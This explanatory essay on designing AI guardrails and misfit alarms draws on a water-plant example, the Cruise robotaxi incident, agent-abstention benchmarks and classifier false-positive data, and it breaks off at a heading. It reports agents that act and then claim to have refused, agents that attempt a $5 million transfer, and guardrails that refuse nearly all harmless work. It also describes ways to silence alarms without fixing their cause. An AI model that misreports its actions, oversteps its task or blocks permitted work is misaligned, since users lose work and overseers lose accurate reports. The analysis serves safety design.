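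A relative comparison works better than an absolute threshold when every option is dangerous. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.05 if the pump stays off and 0.03 if it is restarted. A guardrail with only an absolute threshold of 0.02 would refuse the restart and leave the plant in the more dangerous state. The relative guardrail would allow the restart because it lowers the log-odds of harm. Bengio and colleagues also note that their approach needs no assumption about how much harm would occur anyway.

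The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its guarded answers, over a whole deployment, raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit compared with never answering. But the theorem calculates this increase with the posterior, which may not account for the relevant hazards. If the posterior leaves out the mechanism that bursts the water main, the test for a dangerous Predictor leaves it out too.

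Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten actions each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm, a threshold of 0.5 allows all ten, but together they raise the probability of harm from 0.004 to 0.18. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate condition on the whole deployment, and suggest that designers could divide a total risk budget among the individual answers.

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option and that nothing further happens when the system abstains. They say that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is risky, and that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. They leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

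### How misfit cancels out

The following calculation does not come from their paper. It puts harm bounds for the water plant into their comparison, although their guardrail uses posterior probabilities and not the highest prediction in a cautious set. The restart has its usual harm bound of 0.010. Suppose that leaving the pump off has a harm bound of 0.004. The excess is

$$\operatorname{logit}(0.010) - \operatorname{logit}(0.004) \approx 0.92$$

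The odds of harm are therefore about 2.5 times as high with the restart. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail refuses.

Now the strange pressure pattern appears, and the catch-all hypothesis gets a weight of 0.35, the most that a p-value of 0.001 allowed with a 1% prior. Suppose the designers assume that, if the catch-all is right, harm is certain whatever the agent does. The two bounds become

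$$0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.010 \approx 0.357 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.004 \approx 0.353$$

Now that all the hypotheses fit badly, the excess is only about 0.02, so the guardrail allows the restart it blocked when they fitted well. Adding the same pessimism to every option has made this relative guardrail more permissive.

Part of the drop occurs because the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.006 to 0.0039, since the four original hypotheses now have only 65% of the weight. Most of it comes from the log-odds scale. Under a threshold of 0.5, an action can raise the probability of harm from 0.004 to at most 0.0066, or from 0.353 to at most 0.47.

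The effect also occurs with less extreme pessimism. If the assumed harm for both options is 0.1 instead of 1, the excess still falls to 0.10. Entropy balls have the same problem. A radius of 0.05 nats around both predictions raises the bounds to 0.055 and 0.037, which reduces the excess to about 0.4.

Misfit rarely justifies assuming the same harm whether the pump is on or off, because an engineer who does not know how dangerous either option is has not learned that they are equally dangerous. If the unknown danger were equally great either way, it would give no reason to keep the pump off, and one could defend the result on that basis.

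Bengio and colleagues expect uncertainty to make their guardrail more likely to withhold an answer. If the Predictor is unsure what a safety-relevant statement means, a possible hazardous interpretation should raise the estimated harm from releasing the answer. This is plausible when the hazard arises only if the system releases the answer. The argument doesn't work for the water plant, where an unknown fault could cause harm whether or not the pump runs.

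Subtracting two upper bounds can also understate the danger of acting, even when the hypotheses fit perfectly. Suppose Hypothesis 4 gives a harm probability of 0.010 for the restart and 0.001 for leaving the pump off, while the upper bound for leaving it off, 0.004, comes from Hypothesis 1. In natural-log units, the difference between the bounds is still 0.92, but the excess under Hypothesis 4 is 2.3. A cautious relative guardrail should calculate the excess separately under each hypothesis and take the highest.

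### Keeping the comparison cautious

The most direct fix is to assume less harm from a fallback that engineers have tested. In the table, the harm assumed from the restart if the catch-all is right stays at 1, while the harm assumed from leaving the pump off varies.

| Assumed harm with the pump off, if the catch-all is right | Bound with the pump off | Excess log-odds of the restart |
|---|---|---|
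| 1 | 0.353 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 2.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 4.50 |

The misfit makes the guardrail stricter than it was at 0.92 only if the assumed harm with the pump off is below about 0.51. Choosing a lower figure assumes that the tests apply to a situation that none of the hypotheses describes. Tests with disconnected sensors or a simulated power failure would be more relevant than years of switching the pump off in normal conditions, which would not show this. A spring-loaded valve that closes when the power fails should also get a lower figure than a shutdown procedure that needs accurate pressure readings, because fewer things have to work.

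Designers could instead keep an absolute limit beside the relative one and allow an action only if it passes both. The restart's bound of 0.357 is far above the harm threshold of 0.02, so the guardrail refuses. This rule requires harm figures that are meaningful on their own, including the assumed harm under the catch-all, and the relative comparison was partly designed to avoid needing them. It also assumes that some option meets the limit. Here the pump-off bound of 0.353 exceeds it too, so the designers need another rule for choosing between two unacceptable options. Choosing the option with the lower bound would keep the pump off, but the difference of 0.004 comes entirely from hypotheses that fit the observations poorly.

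A third repair keeps misfit out of the harm figures and uses it as a veto. The excess stays at 0.92, and a strong misfit signal triggers the fallback regardless of the comparison's result. Misfit can't cancel out this way, but the veto assumes that the fallback is safer than every action it blocks.

Whether the fallback is safer can also depend on how long it lasts. If leaving the pump off carries a 0.004 probability of harm each day, the total exceeds the restart's 0.010 on the third day.

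### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the taxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then had to choose between pulling over out of traffic, which was its response to many collisions, and staying where it was. The choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

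The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. According to Fortune (2024), the pedestrian was between the wheels, and the car dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, and misjudged both which part of the car hit her and the car's own position. These errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

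Cruise commissioned that analysis and a separate review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in a commentary for Stanford CIS that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman's (2024) independent analysis of the accident relies on the material that these two investigations made public. The evidence on the central point is still strong, because Cruise admitted in its recall filing that the software misclassified the collision and chose the wrong response.

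No guardrail had refused an action in this case, but it shows how a fallback can fail. Pulling over after a crash is often sensible because a stationary car can cause another crash, but it was the wrong choice with a person under the car. The software chose its response based on an incorrect model of the collision. A guardrail that refuses an action because its hypotheses fit the observations poorly has the same problem if it then uses them to choose between fallbacks.

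When a car cannot identify what it has hit, a better default is the response whose safety depends on the fewest facts. NHTSA, the US regulator, noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Staying still is therefore a better default immediately after an unexplained collision, though not in every situation, as Waymo's stalled taxis showed during the San Francisco power failure.

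This fault would have been hard to find through testing. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such events occur independently, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 10 million miles, and about 300 million miles for a rate below one per 100 million. Cruise used old driving data and simulations to look for similar cases, which requires less driving but only covers situations that its engineers and simulators can represent.

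The company updated the collision software so that the car would have stayed still on 2 October. This fixes the known case, but if the software still chooses a response by classifying the collision, another misclassification could still lead to the wrong response.

The accident also shows why operators need a record of what happens after a stop. Fortune reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed that the car then moved forward. A guardrail's log should include what the fallback did, since an entry that reads only "action refused" could omit the most harmful part of the event.

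### Agents that should stop

A guardrail might leave the fallback to the agent, telling it that something is wrong and expecting it to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents recognize for themselves when they should not act. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent can safely complete one task as requested. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records, that makes it wrong or unsafe to complete, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools.

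When the agent must get both tasks in a pair right, always acting scores zero because it fails the second task, and always refusing scores zero because it fails the first. Acting at random scores at most 25%. A program checks whether the agent took a critical action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and a language model judges whether its final message was a refusal.

The 17 models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but correctly refused only 59.1% of those they should have refused. Each pair of tasks had one to complete and one to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at refusing than at completing tasks. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to refuse the other correctly.

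The models did worst in the category closest to misfit, in which the agent finds conflicting evidence. For example, a file might be labelled the approved 2024 draft while the official registry lists the 2025 version as approved. On average, the models got both tasks right in 28% of these pairs.

The failures took different forms, and they would leave an operator with quite different problems.

| What the agent did when it should have refused | Share of runs |
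|---|---|
| Took no critical action and clearly refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but did not say that it was refusing | 17.8% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

About half the tasks asked only for information, and agents passed or failed those on their final message alone. An agent that stops without explanation does no direct damage, but nobody learns that the task needs attention. An agent that acts and then claims to have refused is the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. Agents did this in 115 runs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it most often, in about one in ten of the runs where they should have refused a task that changes something.

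Lack of information explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the problem appeared partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent the problem. The agents refused about as often when a task would change something (63%) as when it asked only for information (62%). In one task, three models tried to send $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented the transfer.

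The rates come from one run per task, in artificial environments, and from models available by May 2026, so later models may do better. GPT-5.4 was both a test subject and the judge. The experiment had no separate guardrail, so it does not show how often one would fail. It does suggest that a guardrail should block the tool call itself rather than rely on the agent to carry out a refusal, and should report the refusal to the operator from its own records, not from the agent's account.

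### Stopping midway

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent had to cancel a flight and book another. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Stopping at that point left the traveller with no flight, whereas refusing before the cancellation would have kept the original one.

The same can happen at the water plant. Suppose a restart has three steps: close a relief valve, start the pump and reopen the valve. In this invented example, the probability of harm is 0.004 if the agent never begins and 0.010 if it finishes. If a veto stops the agent after the second step, the pump is left running against a closed valve, and the probability of harm is 0.15, the highest of the three.

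The guardrail should therefore include its own possible refusals when it evaluates the plan. If $a$ is the probability that it will stop the agent after the second step, the harm from beginning is

$$(1-a)\times 0.010 + a \times 0.15$$

This exceeds the threshold of 0.02 once $a$ is above about 7%. A restart that would be acceptable without interruptions is too dangerous to begin if the guardrail has a 10% chance of interrupting it. A more sensitive misfit alarm can therefore make a plan more dangerous, unless the guardrail checks the fit before the first step or can retreat safely from each later step.

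Whether an agent can retreat depends on the steps it has already taken. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that receive new instructions while working, separates what an agent has in its memory from what it has changed in the world. Software can always delete the recent part of an agent's memory. The paper divides actions in the world into those that change nothing, those that a further action can compensate for, and those that nothing can repair at an acceptable cost. Buying another seat might compensate for a cancelled flight, but draining a flooded hospital basement would not restore the equipment in it.

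*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists rollback as one way to interrupt an agent. The system returns to a saved checkpoint and carries out compensating actions for steps that have already taken effect. This requires checkpoints, a list of those steps and a compensating action for each tool. Few systems have all of these. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that undoing external effects such as payments was rarer still.

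Compensating actions can also go wrong when the hypotheses fit poorly. Reopening the relief valve is safe only if the pressure behind it is what the agent expects, and the strange pressure pattern is a reason to doubt that. Designers should decide in advance, for each stage, whether the fallback is to finish, reverse or hold, and test that choice with faulty readings. They can also put the harmless steps first. An agent can find a new flight and reserve a seat before cancelling the old one, and the guardrail can check the fit again just before the cancellation.

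## How often such a rule refuses

Even a guardrail whose hypotheses include the true one can refuse almost every action. Bengio and colleagues found this in a simulated game, the *exploding bandit*, which gives an agent up to 25 steps per episode and a choice of 10 actions at each step. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. The reward is the number of those features the action has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about 4.1, the average reward of the best action in a typical episode, so the actions with the highest expected reward are the most likely to cause an explosion.

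The agent knows the features but not the list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and the agent starts with equal weight on all of them and updates the weights after every reward. Bengio and colleagues drew the hidden list from those same 1,024, so realizability held in every episode.

### Refusals without misfit

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails. Each guardrail blocked an action if its harm figure exceeded the harm threshold $C$, and an episode ended if the guardrail blocked all ten actions.

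| Harm figure | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability, available only in a simulation | Almost no explosions at small $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions at small $C$, frequent ones at larger $C$ |
| Highest in the cautious set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Few refusals, frequent explosions |
| Highest in the cautious set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Almost every action refused, few explosions, little reward |
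| Figure from the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm | About as many refusals as with $\alpha$ near 0 |

With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious set did about as well as the posterior average, though it sometimes had both less reward and more explosions. Even using the true probabilities gave poor protection at $C = 0.1$, because $C$ limits only the risk of a single action. If each of 25 actions has a 0.1 probability of harm, 93% of episodes end in an explosion.

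The first step of an episode shows why a tiny $\alpha$ leads to so many refusals. The agent hasn't seen any rewards yet, so all 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight, and an $\alpha$ below 1/1,024 admits them all to the cautious set. Under one of these hypotheses, every feature yields reward. Under that hypothesis, an action with three features has a 13% chance of exceeding the limit, so at $C = 0.1$ only actions with at most two features pass. In about 57% of episodes, all ten actions have more than two features, and the episode ends before the agent acts. At $C = 0.01$, this happens in about 90% of episodes.

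The theorem behind the harm bound requires an $\alpha$ this small. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and above 1/1,024 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate run without refusals, bounds with larger values of $\alpha$ still covered the true harm probability more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because they overestimated the harm from mild actions. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually gave a bound that was too low.

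All these refusals come from uncertainty about which of the 1,024 hypotheses is true. There was no misfit to detect, so the experiment did not test how well a misfit rule works. A misfit alarm would only have added refusals. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem, since some simple hypotheses can fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate adds up to

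Suppose the rule wrongly refuses 1% of actions. If these errors are independent, the probability that a 200-step task has no wrongful refusals is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, so about 87% of tasks have at least one. To reduce that to 5%, the rule could wrongly refuse only about one action in 3,900.

False alarms are unlikely to be independent, because successive decisions use almost the same log. If they come in runs of ten, a 1% rate means one run for every five tasks on average. Only about 18% of tasks then have a refusal, but those tasks lose around ten actions each. Refusals can also cluster because an agent keeps retrying after it is blocked. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents with restricted access to networks, files and administrator commands. The agent ran into at least one restriction in 675 of 2,051 trials, and trials that hit the network restriction had an average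 of 10.5 blocked attempts. These blocks enforced a policy and were not false alarms, but an agent could retry in the same way after a false alarm.

Situations that no hypothesis describes may also be so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose a group of plants takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which involves such a situation. An alarm that detects 90% of these cases and has a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms a day and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

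Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software, and that it may need to be as low as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the plants would have a false alarm every ten days, and about 90% of alarms would be real.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm does. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor marks conversations for later review without blocking them, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. The same rate would be much harder to accept from a guardrail that stops a pump.

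### Wrongful refusals in practice

The refusal rates of recent language model guardrails are only a rough guide to what is achievable, because these guardrails judge whether a request or action is harmful and don't check how well hypotheses fit the observations.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for the company's coding agent. A fast classifier checks actions that aren't on a list of safe ones, and a slower classifier, which reasons before it decides, reviews whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false-positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the full system. But the second stage also raised the miss rate on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized, from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

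Two other studies tested guardrail models on collections of harmful and harmless cases. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge agents' actions, including attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that PolyGuard-8B was one of the better-balanced models at judging prompts.

| Guardrail | Test cases | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful cases missed |
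|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Employees' actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Curated violations | 9% | 15% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | AgentDojo | 10% | 46% |
| PolyGuard-8B | *TRACE* prompts | 9.1% | 9.6% |

Even at 0.4%, 55% of 200-step tasks would include at least one wrongful refusal if the errors were independent. Anthropic considers this tolerable because after a wrongful block the agent usually has to retry only once. The agent receives the reason for the denial and looks for a safer way to do the same thing, and a human takes over after three denials in a row or 20 in total. A misfit veto prevents this recovery because it also blocks every alternative the agent proposes.

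The rate also depends heavily on the kind of case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its latest system for blocking dangerous requests flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Both figures include requests that the system was right to block. On difficult technical material, the predecessor's rate was much higher. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of those in a harder one. A misfit alarm would probably also err most often on unusual work, where the hypotheses have had the least data.

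A stress test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs with vague instructions, points the same way. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the guardrail blocked 19.8% of harmless actions and missed 81% of harmful ones. This second-hand summary is weak evidence, but a large gap between routine traffic and ambiguous tasks is plausible.

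Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin larger for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, a reduction that came partly from a policy change allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities. A falling rate of wrongful refusals therefore doesn't necessarily mean a guardrail has become more accurate.

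### Small errors in a long log

A rule with a misfit alarm can refuse more often over time even if nothing in the plant changes, because its hypotheses are always slightly wrong and a longer log makes the error easier to detect. Bengio and colleagues note that for independent data, the log odds of a true hypothesis over a false one grow on average by their relative entropy with each observation. A relative entropy of 0.004 nats is roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 54.5% of the time. Over 10,000 observations, this adds up to 40 nats, or odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1 against the false hypothesis.

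As with Ba's model-switching agent, a stricter threshold only causes a delay. Odds of 100 to 1 take about 1,150 observations to reach, and odds of a million to 1 take about 3,450.

An error of 0.004 nats may have no bearing on the restart, as when it concerns the control room's heating schedule. But an error of about the same size per restart arises if the true probability of a burst is 0.020, not 0.010, and this error raises the probability of harm to the threshold. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 from the outcomes of restarts would take about 1,200 restarts, with around 24 bursts among them. An alarm can therefore go off over something irrelevant long before it detects an error that should change the decision.

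*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore changes that barely affect a model's performance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does this by setting a tolerance, so an alarm counts as correct only if the average error has risen more than a set margin above its original level. For the plant, the designers could set a tolerance for errors in predicting pressure. They could also correct the part of each hypothesis that fits poorly and recalculate the harm bound. If no plausible correction moves the bound across $C$, the guardrail can record the misfit without refusing the action.

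Both methods depend on knowing which errors are relevant to harm. A guardrail that refuses an action whenever it detects any error will eventually refuse every action.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole deployment

Repeated checks produce false alarms even when the hypotheses are exactly right. A check with a 1% threshold, run once a day on fresh data, has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Statisticians can limit this chance with *e-values*, which are nonnegative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the hypotheses are adequate. An e-value is like the payout from betting one unit against the hypotheses at fair or worse odds. According to *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), the simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio between an alternative and the hypothesis being tested.

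Someone who reinvests all the winnings after each observation has a total of

$$M_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_t$$

Ville's inequality, which also underlies the harm bound, says that if the hypothesis is true,

$$P\left(M_t \text{ ever reaches } 1/\delta\right) \le \delta$$

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. By the same reasoning, an alarm that sounds when $M_t$ reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the deployment lasts. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) adds that this limit holds no matter when or why monitoring stops.

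Suppose a hypothesis gives the strange pressure pattern a probability of one in a million per entry, and the alternative gives it one in a thousand. Each ordinary entry then multiplies $M_t$ by about 0.999, and the strange pattern multiplies it by 1,000. If the pattern appears after 1,000 ordinary entries, $M_t$ rises from 0.37 to 368 and triggers the alarm. If it appears after 3,000, $M_t$ rises only to about 50, which is too low to trigger the alarm without more evidence.

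With four hypotheses, the designers can divide by the highest of their likelihoods for the whole log. The resulting total is never higher than it would be in a bet against the true hypothesis alone, so the false-alarm limit still holds, provided the designers choose how to bet on each entry before seeing it. Lanzani's ratio picks the best-fitting alternative afterwards, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

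The method doesn't limit how many real misfits the alarm misses or how long it takes to detect them, since a bet on the wrong alternative may never win enough to raise the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats fast detection as a separate aim. The method also doesn't ensure that most alarms are real. If 1,000 agents each have an alarm with a 1% limit on false alarms, up to ten false alarms are expected, and if real misfits are rarer than false alarms, most alarms will be false.

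A test that bets against the hypotheses being exactly right will also eventually reject any fixed hypothesis that is slightly wrong, if the alternative it bets on is good enough. To allow for small errors, designers can add a tolerance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proves that the limit on false alarms holds however the data change, as long as the expected loss stays within the tolerance at every step.

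The threshold can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes a test with a 5% limit on false rejections that falsely rejects only 3.2% of the time. Designers who fix the length of the deployment in advance can sometimes use a lower threshold and detect misfits sooner, but they may lose control of false alarms if the system runs for longer than planned. The lower threshold is therefore a poor choice for a guardrail with no planned end date.

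### When refusing prevents learning

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm, but not how long the refusals last. Suppose the guardrail keeps a separate $M_t$ for restarts, and chance alone raises it to 100. The guardrail then blocks all restarts, so no new restart enters the log and $M_t$ stays at 100. A false alarm that had at most a 1% chance of occurring therefore blocks restarts permanently. The designers could reset $M_t$ to 1 after a while, but each reset adds another chance of a false alarm, again at most 1%, and if the misfit is real, resetting lets dangerous restarts through again.

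This lock-in can occur even without misfit. In the exploding bandit, a very cautious guardrail ($C = 0.1$) initially allows only actions with at most two features. The rewards from these actions carry no information about the other eight features, so the agent can't learn whether those are safe. If the guardrail blocks all ten actions, the episode ends and the agent learns nothing.

Refusals can also make it harder to measure how well a system works. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic sequences, tested language models on 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. The paper's error rates for these models leave out the refused sequences, so they cover only about half of the test and miss most of the effect of refusing.

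One reply is that the agent can do harmless experiments. If an operator suspects that a new valve causes the strange pressure pattern, the agent can close the valve with the pump off and see whether the pattern appears. Under the original hypotheses, the pattern had a probability of one in a million, so a single trial could almost settle the question. Showing that restarts are safe takes far longer, because the plant would need 149 restarts without a burst to be 95% confident that the burst probability is below 0.02. It could run the pump on a closed test loop, but that would reveal little about an old main outside the loop. The guardrail also can't use the failed hypotheses to judge whether an experiment is harmless, so it must rely on something else, such as a physical barrier between the pump and the main.

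Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to limit overcaution. The mentor's demonstrations can provide data while the agent's own restarts are blocked, but the mentor's choices determine what the system learns. Operators who always lower the pressure before a restart provide no data about restarts at 7 bar. That may not matter if the agent can copy them. It matters more if demonstrations are rare, because at one restart a week, 149 restarts take almost three years.

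Extending the hypothesis class requires no dangerous actions, and the existing log can rule out some of the new hypotheses. But the guardrail can then refuse actions because the data leave too many hypotheses open, instead of because every hypothesis fits poorly. Adding one more feature to the exploding bandit would double the number of hypotheses to 2,048 and halve the $\alpha$ that the guarantee requires. At the plant, some of the new hypotheses will predict that a restart is dangerous, and the log can't rule them out while the guardrail blocks restarts. Extending the class therefore works best alongside experiments or demonstrations that can test the new hypotheses.

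Anthropic's experience with biology questions shows that a guardrail can become less restrictive without first allowing what it blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this reduced redirected biology requests by about 85%, though Anthropic says the classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests.

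This was possible because an expert can often judge whether a question is harmless without seeing the answer. An engineer can inspect a pipe or valve before a restart, but some faults appear only under pressure. Designers should therefore work out which observations could clear a misfit alarm before they install it, and make sure the guardrail allows a safe way to get them.

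## Why persistent alarms get tuned out, and what prevents it

A misfit alarm that nobody can clear keeps the pump off, so the people who need the pump will want the alarm to stop. Changing the alarm takes minutes, but finding what set it off may take months. The change may be reasonable, since most alarms can be false, but it silences true alarms just as easily.

### Silencing an alarm without removing its cause

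The simplest way to tune out a persistent alarm is to raise the misfit threshold. Suppose the average excess loss $m$ has settled at 0.06 nats and the guardrail refuses actions when $m$ is above 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.07 ends the refusals, but the hypotheses fit as badly as before. Small increases also add up unnoticed if reviewers compare each one only with the previous setting; for example, ten increases of 10% multiply the threshold by about 2.6.

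Designers may instead let the threshold adjust to recent values. Suppose the guardrail calculates the misfit once an hour and sounds an alarm when the latest value exceeds the 99th percentile of the last 30 days. In normal conditions this gives about seven alarms a month. Then a valve begins to stick, and every new misfit value is higher than all the values from before the fault. After just over seven hours, the new values make up more than 1% of the 720 in the window, and the threshold rises into their range. From then on, the probability of an alarm $t$ hours after the valve began to stick is about $7.2/t$.

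| Time since the valve began to stick | Share of hours with an alarm |
|---|---|
| First 7 hours | 100% |
| 1 day | 30% |
| 1 week | 4% |
| 30 days | 1% |

After a month, the alarm sounds no more often than it did before the fault, even though the valve still sticks. This happens however large the fault is, because the percentile compares recent values only with each other, much as the posterior compares hypotheses only with each other. A gradual fault is even harder to notice. If the misfit rises steadily by one standard deviation of its hourly variation every 30 days, the alarm sounds in fewer than 3% of hours, year after year. Engineers can avoid both problems by taking the percentile from a fixed period in which they confirmed that the hypotheses fitted well.

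Someone can also change the hypotheses until the check passes. Suppose that under all four hypotheses, pressure readings scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and one reading is 0.5 bar off. The chance of a reading at least that far off is about one in 1.7 million. If the designers widen the standard deviation to 0.3 bar, the chance becomes about one in ten and the alarm stops. They have learned nothing about the pipes, so the harm bound for the restart is still 0.010.

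The designers' wider noise reduces log loss by 10 nats on the odd reading but adds an average of 0.65 nats on each ordinary one, so after 16 ordinary readings the hypotheses predict worse overall than before. The misfit signal $m$ does not rise with this added loss because it subtracts the expected loss, which is higher for noisier hypotheses. On ordinary readings, $m$ would instead fall to about −0.44, so a guardrail should also treat a value far below zero as a misfit.

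A vague hypothesis has a similar effect. Suppose the designers add to each hypothesis a 1% chance that any entry is "something else", split equally among 1,000 possible patterns. A simulated log of 1,000 entries then contains about ten such entries, so a single strange pressure pattern no longer stands out. Unlike the catch-all hypothesis, "something else" comes with no assumed harm, so adding it stops the alarm without changing the harm bound.

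The plant can also keep showing the misfit on a screen and recording it in the log, but have the guardrail allow the restart anyway. This is a sensible way to try out a new alarm for a few weeks, but it is dangerous to leave in place.

Finally, a human who has to review each flagged action may start approving all of them. This case is the hardest to find in an audit because no setting has changed.

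### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have the best counts of how many alarms people are exposed to. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

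Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using the recorded signals and a written protocol, and found 88.8% of them false. One patient with weak signals in most of the heart leads accounted for 45% of these alarms, which makes the figure less representative. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

Another patient had a lasting irregular heart rhythm, atrial fibrillation, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The staff could already see on the monitor what was setting off these alarms, and the constant alarms would have made any new danger harder to notice.

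If noise on the heart signal continued for long enough, the monitors also suspended all rhythm detection, including detection of lethal rhythms, and sounded a technical alarm. A guardrail that drops its misfit check whenever the data are too poor would have the same flaw, and would depend on someone noticing one more alarm.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. The main evidence on the consequences is a set of incident reports. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the Joint Commission, a US body that accredits hospitals, describes 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which were fatal. Staff had inappropriately turned off alarm signals in 36 of the 98 events, and improper settings contributed to 21. The Joint Commission names alarm fatigue, in which staff stop noticing or responding to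 alarms, as the most common contributing factor. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and the Joint Commission cautions against using the reports to draw conclusions about how often such events happen.

These reports show that people have died after alarms went unanswered, but they can't show how much each additional alarm reduces attention. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that evidence on the size of this effect is lacking, although researchers generally accept that more alarms mean more fatigue.

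### One second of delay in Tempe

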